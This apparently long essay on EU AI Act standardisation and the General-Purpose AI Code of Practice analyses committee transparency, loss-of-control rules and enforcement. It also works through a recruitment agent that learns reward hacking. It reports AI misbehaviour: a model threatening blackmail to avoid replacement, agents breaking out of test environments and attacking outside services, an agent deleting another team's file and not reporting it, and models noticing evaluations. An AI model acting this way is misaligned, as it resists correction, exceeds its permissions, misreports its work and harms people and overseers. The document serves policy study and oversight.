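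Estimating the risk would be harder than including it. The company could measure the effect of career gaps because it knew what to change in the CVs. But nobody can estimate the probability of a preference that nobody has thought to test for, and without that probability the company has little to compare with its limit.

### Who sits on the committee

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, reported that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. Six months later it complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work.

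In its reply, the European Commission identified a different majority, citing a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025. The results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together make up more than half of the experts.

Both counts could be accurate. An independent consultant who advises technology companies might be counted as industry in one and as independent in the other, which is why the campaigners want consultants to name their clients. Outsiders can't resolve the difference because the questionnaire's results are on an internal platform, where each expert's entry shows only the national standards body that appointed them. The Commission keeps no official figures.

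The leadership of the drafting groups weakens the case that industry controls the work. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for both quality management and risk management. The European Trade Union Confederation chairs the task group on inclusiveness. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The environmental group ECOS mostly just follows the work.

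Influence depends on money and staff time as well as seats. The trade unions receive an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for their work on standards in every field, including machinery and AI. ANEC gets €1.37 million. A large technology company can pay several engineers to attend every meeting on a single standard, and people who bring a draft paragraph usually have more say than those who comment on it later.

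The Commission openly defends industry's role, arguing that the work needs highly technical people and that companies are the main users of the result. Campaigners proposed applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission rejected this because no company that sells AI systems could then take part. That is a fair objection to excluding such companies, but hardly one to publishing a list of the participants and their employers.

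### What the public can see

JTC 21 doesn't publish its agendas, minutes or membership. When campaigners asked the Commission for them, the department responsible replied that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing the experts' affiliations. However, five of the department's officials can open the committee's folders online.

Finished standards are easier to obtain than drafts because the Court's *Public.Resource.Org* judgment of 2024 found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission accepts that it must release standards that are part of EU law. Since 14 October 2026, a rejected applicant should therefore be able to request EN 18286 from the Commission, although the standards bodies still sell it. But the Commission argues that drafts have no legal effect yet and that releasing the preparatory papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's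 commercial interests.

People therefore gain the right to read a standard only once it is too late to change it. The public enquiry is meant to make up for this, and sometimes it does. Greece's standards body put the complete quality management draft on its website, but the free sample of the risk management draft stops in the middle of the definitions.

In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to minutes and lists of participants. She wanted to know whether the Commission could legally require more openness from the standards bodies.

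The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She thought the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review of finished standards was meaningful. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office publicised these two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

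The suggestions don't bind the Commission, but they are timely because it set out a plan to reform standard-setting in October 2026.

### The dispute over delegation

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made the main objection early, in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They expected much of the real rule-making to happen in the standards, because following a standard is cheaper than interpreting the law yourself. Private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights would then be making value judgements, such as how much unfairness to tolerate. Groups with that experience often lacked the money and technical knowledge to take part.

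The Commission partly concedes the point about experience, since its request instructs CEN and CENELEC to "gather relevant expertise" on fundamental rights and data protection. But the risk management draft is not quite what Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius feared, because it leaves each provider, rather than the committee, to decide how much unfairness is acceptable.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford predicted this in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the EU AI Act* (2024). They argued that standards bodies tend to avoid hard ethical questions and write down whatever people already agree on, which leaves the unanswered questions to the companies that develop or use AI.

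The same three researchers also criticised the idea of acceptable risk itself. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) argues that the EU oversimplifies trust by treating an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. People's trust also depends on the institutions that use a system, so they may trust a system that doesn't deserve it or distrust one that does. The applicant with the career gap had no part in choosing the 1% limit and has probably never heard of it, so calling the sorter trustworthy because it meets that limit wouldn't give her a reason to trust it.

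The engineers have a strong but limited case for leaving the level open. As with Article 15, no single number would suit every product, and a committee of AI specialists is badly placed to choose one for each. The Commission adds that it reviews every standard before citing it, and that Parliament and the member states can object afterwards.

These safeguards would catch a standard that contradicts the Act, but they are less useful when the standard leaves undefined something the Act also leaves undefined. The legislators required risks to be "acceptable", the Commission asked for a standard covering everything in Article 9, and the draft standard requires the provider to define "acceptable". Even if the Ombudsman found that each institution had done its job properly, the CV sorter's maker would still be the first to choose a number for acceptable risk.

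Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose making such choices public. Standards would set minimum rules for testing, documentation and public reporting, so that the people affected could judge the result. The CV company would have to publish its 1% limit and the test behind it. An employer or a trade union could then ask why a competitor had managed half a per cent.

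## General-purpose models: where alignment entered the rules

The standards that the Commission requested from CEN and CENELEC cover a CV-sorting system but not the language model inside it. Legislators wrote most of the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models in 2023, two years after the Commission proposed the Act.

That proposal sorted AI by use, which works badly for a model that can write poems, rank job applicants and write code. The Council was already drafting provisions on general-purpose AI in 2022. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, the subject became one of the most contested in the negotiations. In June 2023, Parliament voted for duties on the makers of "foundation models", its term for large models with many uses. France, Germany and Italy later argued for codes of conduct instead. The December 2023 deal combined binding duties, with extra ones for the most capable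 models, and a voluntary code that explains how to meet them.

The wording on alignment came from diplomacy and had little to do with the 2019 Guidelines. Parliament had wanted model makers to follow general principles based on the Guidelines, but in the final law those principles appear only in the preamble. Recital 110, one of the preamble's numbered paragraphs, lists risks that international approaches have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same phrase is in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU had endorsed at a summit in England five weeks before the deal on the law. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. The expert group had mostly cut this subject from its draft, but it returned within five years.

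A recital explains a law's purpose but creates no duties of its own, so the Commission could not fine a company for breaching recital 110. However, Nolte and colleagues point out that the EU's Court of Justice has given recitals great weight, so a judge deciding whether the binding articles cover misaligned models would probably start with that recital.

### What Articles 51 to 55 require

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is

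C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D the number of tokens it trains on. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold. With 70 billion parameters and the same data, it needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ and stays under.

Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model reaches the threshold or the provider knows that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold. Articles 53 and 54 apply to general-purpose models more widely and cover documentation, copyright, a public summary of the training data, and a representative in the EU for foreign providers.

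The extra duties for models with systemic risk are in Article 55. Their providers must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including the sources of those risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
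- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

The word "alignment" appears in Annex XI, which lists the documents a provider must keep, but only as an example of how a provider might adapt its model. Article 55 doesn't mention alignment or loss of control, so whether a provider has to look for unwanted goals depends on what counts as a systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, with a significant impact on the EU market, that can spread widely through the products built on a model. Resistance to being shut down could fit this definition, but a mild preference for applicants who row probably wouldn't, because much simpler models can have that preference too.

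### How the Code came to name loss of control

The Code of Practice settles the question for companies that follow it. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has warned for years about losing control of AI. They worked for nine months, and companies, civil society and researchers commented on several drafts.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, but the final safety and security chapter, published in July, has ten. The first draft listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. The final version has four that every provider must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination moved to a longer list of examples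 for providers to consider. This emphasis is almost the reverse of that in the high-risk rules, where bias is a central concern and loss of control does not appear.

The Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

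The drafters also listed ten "propensities", meaning a model's inclinations or tendencies, as potential sources of systemic risk. The term comes very close to a model's goals. Six of the ten could look like this in the council's housing agent:

| Propensity in the Code | Possible behaviour of the agent |
|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent | It refuses doubtful claims because that clears the queue faster. |
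| Lawlessness | It ignores a claimant's legal right to submit missing papers. |
| Harmful resistance to goal modification | It undoes a change that its developers made to its instructions. |
| "Power-seeking" | It collects passwords that it doesn't need for any claim. |
| "Colluding" with other AI systems | It and the agent that checks its work let each other's mistakes through. |
| Lack of performance reliability | It misreads one scanned form in fifty. |

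Reliability, the main subject of Article 15, is only one item on this list. Providers are to examine each propensity as a source of risk, but they may still release a model with some of these propensities if they conclude that the resulting risk is acceptable.

### How a provider decides that a risk is acceptable

The provider sets its own criteria, much as the maker of the CV sorter would under the draft standard on risk management. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. For loss of control, a model might reach the lowest tier when it can run a short program unsupervised, and a higher tier when it can copy itself to another company's server. The provider must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

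Under the Code, providers must define the tiers by capability and "may additionally" include propensities. A provider can therefore accept a model because it is too weak to escape, without showing that it has no tendency to try. This argument is sensible for a weak model, and abilities are usually easier to measure than tendencies, but it fails once the model is capable enough to escape. The provider must then rely on its safeguards or on evidence about how the model behaves, and the Code lets the provider decide how much of that evidence is enough.

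This freedom has limits. The provider must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that somebody might get around. If the risk isn't acceptable, it must withhold, restrict or recall the model until the risk becomes acceptable. It must also explain its reasoning to the AI Office, whereas the maker of a CV sorter can keep its reasoning on file until an authority asks for it.

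### The tests

The Code requires evaluations that are at least state of the art. They must include both fixed sets of questions and open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Testers have to bring out the model's full abilities and minimise the risk that it deceives them, for example by deliberately underperforming. They must also give the model the tools it would have in real use, so a provider can't test it only as a chatbot if it will be sold as an agent with access to bank accounts.

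The Code's rules on reproducibility and external validity apply to these tests. Testers should have enough time, and 20 business days is appropriate for most risks. Where needed, they should also have access to the model's internal calculations and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Outside evaluators must normally run tests too.

A provider can skip the outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The new model's benchmark scores can be no more than slightly higher, and the provider must not know of any difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. This saves work on minor variants. But the 100 copies of BERT behaved very differently despite scoring almost the same on the standard test, and a provider that has not looked for such differences won't know of any. The Code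 tells providers to allow for uncertainty, but this helps only if they take it seriously.

### The Framework and the Model Report

Each provider must give the AI Office two documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company manages systemic risk in general, including its tiers. The Model Report applies this to a particular model. Suppose a company notifies the Commission on 4 January 2027 that a new model will pass the threshold, and releases it on 1 March:

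| Latest date | Duty under the Code |
|---|---|
| 1 February | Approve the Framework internally |
| Five business days after approval | Give the AI Office the full Framework |
| 1 March | Give the AI Office the Model Report |
| 22 March | Extended deadline for the full report, if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith and has an interim one |
| 1 September | Update the report, if the model is still among the company's most capable and no exemption applies |

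In the Model Report, the provider must state the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and the standing instructions that come before each conversation. The provider must also describe the model's propensities and include the relevant test results, with at least five random examples from each relevant test. Readers can then compare the model's intended behaviour with its actual behaviour. By contrast, the technical file for a high-risk system need only state what the provider designed the system to optimise for.

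Most people will not be able to make that comparison, because providers have to publish only a summary of each document, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Some developers were already publishing this kind of evidence. In May 2025, two months before the final Code, Anthropic released a report on its model Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails indicating that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When the emails implied that the replacement shared its values, Claude Opus 4 still threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

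This looks like harmful resistance to being replaced, and a provider would now have to consider it under the risk of loss of control. The 84% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use because Anthropic built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. The model is also long out of date. The example shows why the Code requires sample outputs and a description of the test conditions. Without them, a reader could easily mistake 84% for the chance that an AI office assistant would blackmail its user.

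### When something goes wrong

Article 55 requires incident reports "without undue delay", and the Code sets the deadlines. Most match those in the draft standard on quality management, but providers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches include a model copying its own parameters out of secure storage, which the drafters call self-exfiltration.

The reports must eventually contain a root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguard that failed. Providers keep the records for at least five years. By comparison, the log of a wrongly refused housing claim can be deleted after six months.

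The security rules also count AI models, along with disgruntled employees, as possible "insider threats". Providers are to run models in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what the models can access. Article 15, by contrast, protects high-risk systems against "unauthorised third parties", which implies that the attacker comes from outside.

### A weaker legal effect than a standard

The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) calls the Code a "co-regulatory instrument". Its legal effect differs from that of a harmonised standard in several ways:

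| | Harmonised standard | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | CEN and CENELEC | Independent experts appointed by the Commission |
| Access | On sale | Free |
| Effect of following it | The law presumes that the provider meets the requirements covered | The provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance |
| Effect of not following it | The provider must show compliance in another way | The same |
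| Duration | As long as the Official Journal reference stands | Until a harmonised standard covers the same duties |

A company that follows the Code therefore has a good argument but no legal presumption in its favour. Breaking a commitment under the Code does not in itself breach the Act, so the Commission would have to show that the company had also failed to meet Article 55. But the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

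OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no large Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55, so Meta has to show in its own way that it assesses systemic risks. It would have difficulty defending a method much weaker than its competitors'.

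### What the AI Office can do

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the powers, which the AI Office exercises for the Commission:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Test a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a provider to meet its duties or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
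| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access. Before it orders anything under Article 93, it normally talks to the provider, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described some of the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies stop people,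 or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

Most of this concerns security and procedure. The topics Virkkunen named publicly did not include the goals models tend to pursue, although the question about theft by an AI comes close.

### The first cases

The AI Office soon had something more specific to ask about. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in from a company blog post. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

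More cases followed in September. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and researchers described an earlier attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a library of software packages. The Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was time for the companies "to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

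In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) relays a Euronews report that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered these insufficient. In its first requests, the AI Office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Several more steps are needed before a request for information can lead to a fine.

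The companies may have a defence in Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act therefore does not cover the tests. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law. The Commission could reply that the exemption excludes "testing in real-world conditions", and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as something a provider sets up for a system's intended purpose, and nobody set up these break-ins. If the lawyers are right, the duties would start too late for many of the accidents described in the chapter on loss of control, because a developer is likely to see dangerous behaviour in its own laboratory first.

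### Who answers for the risk inside the company

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, is a legal interpretation of Commitment 8 of the Code, which covers who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. The document divides the work into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also compares the rules with good practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist.

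A head of product, for example, can own the risk from a new model. But under the arrangement that the Code presumes to be adequate, a senior manager who isn't in charge of research or products has to support and monitor the assessment, and a third person tells the board whether the process works. This makes it harder for the person who wants to release a model to be the only judge of its safety. As with EN 18286, though, official guidance has started with how the company is organised, and the interpretation doesn't set an acceptable level of misalignment.

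The AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. The AI Act's Scientific Panel, which can alert the Office to dangerous models, met in person for the first time on 23 November.

### Is loss of control too speculative to regulate?

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, says studies haven't shown that any deployed model has lasting goals of its own that conflict with human control. But it adds that models have taken harmful actions associated with the same risk, such as exploiting loopholes or concealing information in pursuit of an assigned or learned objective.

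The break-ins of 2026 strengthen the case for the rules, even if none of the models involved had a lasting goal. Hugging Face needed protection regardless of why the agent attacked it. The Code's definition of loss of control depends on whether people can direct, modify or shut down a model, which a provider can at least partly test. The chapter is weaker on probability. Providers must estimate how likely each risk is, but they may give a word such as "moderate" instead of a number, and for loss of control a number would often be little more than a guess.

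### The cost, and companies that test themselves

Following a code this long takes many people. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, noted that the code arrived in a difficult political climate, when the EU was trying to cut red tape and catch up in AI. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the chairs' main answer was that they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. Most of these are very large companies, and smaller ones can submit less detailed reports.

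The chairs were more worried about the regulator's resources. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Just before enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size can read reports from a dozen companies but will struggle to repeat many of the tests, so it will have to trust much of what the companies tell it.

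Who runs the tests therefore matters more. A provider chooses its own tiers, tests its own model and decides whether to release it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that giving providers this much discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents. In the survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 76 experts assessed 27 possible safety measures. The three that stood out were incident reporting, pre-release risk assessments and pre-release audits by third parties.

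The Code includes all three, and it requires outside evaluators to be financially independent of the provider. It also protects independent researchers from legal retaliation for testing models after release, if they follow certain rules. The main gap is that a provider may go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty, but it decides how much. A list of evaluators approved by the AI Office would make this exception much harder to abuse.

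### A threshold that counts calculations

The amount of computing used in training is a crude measure of danger. Developers keep getting better results from the same number of operations, so a newer model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations may be more capable than an older one trained with 2 × 10²⁵. A model can also improve after its main training, for example when it gets better tools or more time to work on each answer. The amount of computing is also not a measure of a model's goals, since two developers could use the same amount and produce one model that accepts correction and another that resists it.

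The threshold is useful because a company can apply it before training ends, when nobody can yet test the finished model. It is only a starting point, since the Commission can change the number, designate a smaller model with comparable capabilities, or accept that a larger one poses no systemic risk.

The chairs of the Code thought the threshold might soon catch too many models. They cited estimates that hundreds could exceed it within a few years, up from a handful when the law passed. They wanted the Commission to raise it, consider measures of capability as well, and give providers a quick way to challenge the presumption. These changes would also preserve their answer to the complaint about cost, because a chapter written for 15 large companies would be much harder to justify if it also applied to a university spin-off.

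## Would the rules catch a system that pursues the wrong goal?

The Code's rules on misalignment apply to the few companies that make the most capable models. A company that builds a recruitment tool on one of those models has to follow the high-risk rules instead, and it can give the tool a new goal by training it further.

Suppose a company sells employers an agent that searches a database of applicants, picks ten for each job and writes a short profile of each applicant it picks. A recruiter reads the profiles and decides whom to interview. The company trained the agent on recruiters' decisions, counting an approval as a success and a rejection as a failure. It wanted the agent to find suitable people, but the agent learned to write persuasive profiles.

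### How approvals could teach the wrong goal

The company used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that developers must design such training carefully because models can settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

In the example, call an applicant suitable if an experienced assessor who read the whole application would want to interview them. Busy recruiters who see only the profiles might approve candidates at these rates:

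| | Plain profile | Persuasive profile |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicant | 80% | 95% |
| Unsuitable applicant | 30% | 85% |

Suppose half of the applicants who look plausible at first glance are suitable. An agent that picks among them carelessly and describes them plainly wins approval for 55% of its candidates. If it picks more carefully, so that 90% of its candidates are suitable, approval rises to 75%. If it instead keeps picking carelessly but learns to write persuasively, approval rises to 90%.

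Careful searching adds 20 percentage points to the approval rate when profiles are plain, but only four when they are persuasive. An agent that searched carefully and wrote persuasive profiles would reach 94%, so training still slightly favours careful searching. If the company also rewards speed, the agent will probably stop searching carefully.

Approval was a flawed reward, but a model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. The agents earned their reward only by getting the coin, which was always at the far right end of the level during training.

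The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the right had earned the same reward during training, so training gave the agents no way to tell which was the intended goal.

In another of the team's games, agents earned rewards by opening chests, which required keys. They trained in levels with few keys and many chests. In levels with many keys and few chests, they kept collecting keys they no longer needed.

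These were small programs playing simple games, but the same thing could happen in recruitment even if every recruiter read every application in full. If all the suitable applicants in the training data also had well-written CVs, the agent could not learn from the approvals which of the two mattered. The CoinRun agents improved when the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels. The recruitment company could likewise add suitable applicants with badly written CVs to the training data, but only if it had thought of the problem.

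### A compliance file with nothing wrong in it

Before selling the agent, the company tests it on 1,000 candidates, half of whom are suitable, and records the results:

| Requirement | What the file shows | What the file leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Recruiters approved 900 of the 1,000, so the company declares 90% | Only 500 were suitable |
| Robustness | With misspelt and badly formatted applications, recruiters approved 890 | The agent writes persuasively about messy applications too |
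| Logging | The log contains every search, profile and decision | No entry records whether a candidate was suitable |
| Human oversight | A recruiter decided on every candidate and rejected 100 | Recruiters approved 425 of the 500 unsuitable candidates |

The 100 rejections make the file look better, because they show that recruiters overrule the agent. A competitor whose agent searches carefully and writes plainly would have to declare an accuracy of 75%, although 90% of its candidates are suitable. An employer who compared the two declarations would buy the worse product.

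The agent could also pass many of the checks that Buscemi and colleagues drew up. Their oversight checks include whether a person can take control at any time and whether the logs would reveal tampering. Their robustness checks include whether the system's confidence matches its performance. An agent that correctly expects recruiters to approve 90% of its candidates would pass that check.

None of this requires dishonesty. The company chose a metric that was easy to collect, and every number in the file is true.

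### Where the problem could still come to light

The data governance rules could expose the problem early. Article 10 requires providers to set out their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". The company would have to write down that it treats an approval as a sign of suitability, and a reader might question that assumption.

An assessor would need only 50 hours to read 200 of the applications that recruiters approved, at 15 minutes each. But the result depends on when the company does the check. Before training, when recruiters were reading plain profiles, about 145 of the 200 (73%) would have been suitable. After training, only about 106 (53%) would be, which is hardly better than picking plausible applicants at random. Training the agent to win approvals removed most of the information that an approval gave about whether an applicant was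 suitable. A provider that examined its data carefully, but only before training, could therefore miss the problem.

Risk management continues after the sale, so it gives the company more chances to discover the wrong goal. The difficulty is deciding what harm the agent does. An employer who interviews unsuitable people loses time and money, but Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A suitable applicant whom the agent passes over loses a fair chance at a job, which is most clearly a question of fundamental rights if it happens more often to a protected group. It might well, because it is easier to write persuasively about someone with an unbroken career at famous companies than about a mother returning to work. The company might then discover the wrong goal through its discriminatory side effects.

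Providers must also test a system against metrics that are appropriate to its intended purpose. If the company's stated purpose is to find suitable candidates, the approval rate is a poor metric and an auditor could object to it. If the stated purpose is to prepare shortlists for recruiters to approve, the approval rate is an appropriate metric.

Monitoring after the sale may be the best chance to catch the problem, because interviews reveal what the profiles did not show. An employer now finds 47 unsuitable people in every 100 it interviews, up from 27. Its interviewers will probably complain, although they may blame the labour market. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its product performs, which can include data from customers. The provider's dashboard will still show a 90% approval rate if it collects only approvals, but the provider could notice the problem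 within weeks if it also asks for interview results.

The employer has those results but no clear duty to pass them on unless the instructions for use require it. Gardhouse and colleagues are concerned that the Act requires so little of deployers, who may have the most control over an agent in use because they choose its tools, permissions and surroundings.

### How often current agents cheat

Reward hacking is now common enough for an outside company to track it. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. Researchers ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and counted how often the agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks.

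Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that an agent counted as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached a goal in a way that undermined it, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. One agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

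Some of the results below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the rest from the tracker itself:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

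The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so a provider's choice of model could matter a great deal. But the rates also depend on the tasks. An older test, the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and found rates between 0% and 13.9%. Neither test involved recruitment, and a model that scores low can still learn bad behaviour when another company trains it on approvals.

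Cheating is also easier to count when it leaves an obvious trace, such as a deleted file. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) notes that researchers usually rely on people or AI judges to spot reward hacking, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni therefore builds loopholes into the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. The recruitment company could borrow the idea by having assessors agree which of 50 invented applicants are suitable, adding all 50 to its database, and seeing which ones the agent recommends.

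Models that learn to cheat during training may also go on to more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. InternetUA reports that this happened in an Anthropic study from August 2026.

### Models that consider whether they are in a test

Tests before sale are useful only if a system behaves much the same way afterwards. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) looks at this, among other things. It was published by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests models before their release. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that in 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

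A model can consider whether it is being tested without behaving differently as a result, just as a careful employee might wonder whether an odd request was a test and then do the job as usual. But AISI can't exclude the more worrying explanation, that the model does behave differently. After an earlier evaluation in which two other Claude models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, AISI wrote that it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew about the test.

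Anthropic's own figures provide a little more evidence about behaviour. The company examined the model's internal calculations during automated audits and had a judge score each transcript. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, since a model that is more careful in tests would look safer than it is, while one that treats a test as a game might look less safe.

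The recruitment agent writes persuasive profiles both in tests and in real use, so a better metric would be enough to show that it pursues the wrong goal. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even a good metric could give a misleading result before sale. Interview results from real vacancies would then be better evidence.

### Two readings of the Act

Lawyers could disagree about whether the Act already covers wrong goals. On a broad reading, its general terms are wide enough to cover them without amendment. On a narrow reading, the Act follows product-safety law, under which a product has a fixed function and a fault is a departure from it, so the rules would miss a system that reliably pursues the wrong goal.

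The definition of intended purpose supports the broad reading because it covers what the provider writes in its instructions, technical documents and "promotional or sales materials and statements". A company whose website promises the best person for every job can't easily argue that its agent was only meant to win approvals. Recital 75 in the preamble also supports the broad reading. It calls for resilience against "harmful or otherwise undesirable" behaviour that results from limitations within a system, and a goal that the agent picked up from a flawed reward could be such a limitation.

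The company also could not plausibly call the risk unforeseeable. The expert group asked about this kind of behaviour in ALTAI in 2020. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind AISI's post, states that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended.

Gardhouse and colleagues come closer to the narrow reading. They argue that Article 15 regulates performance by using accuracy, consistency and robustness as substitutes, instead of requiring an agent to act as people expect. These substitutes work for a credit-scoring model, whose predictions someone can check, but they work badly for an agent that distributes scarce housing assistance. That agent has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Often no single decision is correct, so the accuracy figure may mean little, and measuring consistency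 then doesn't help much.

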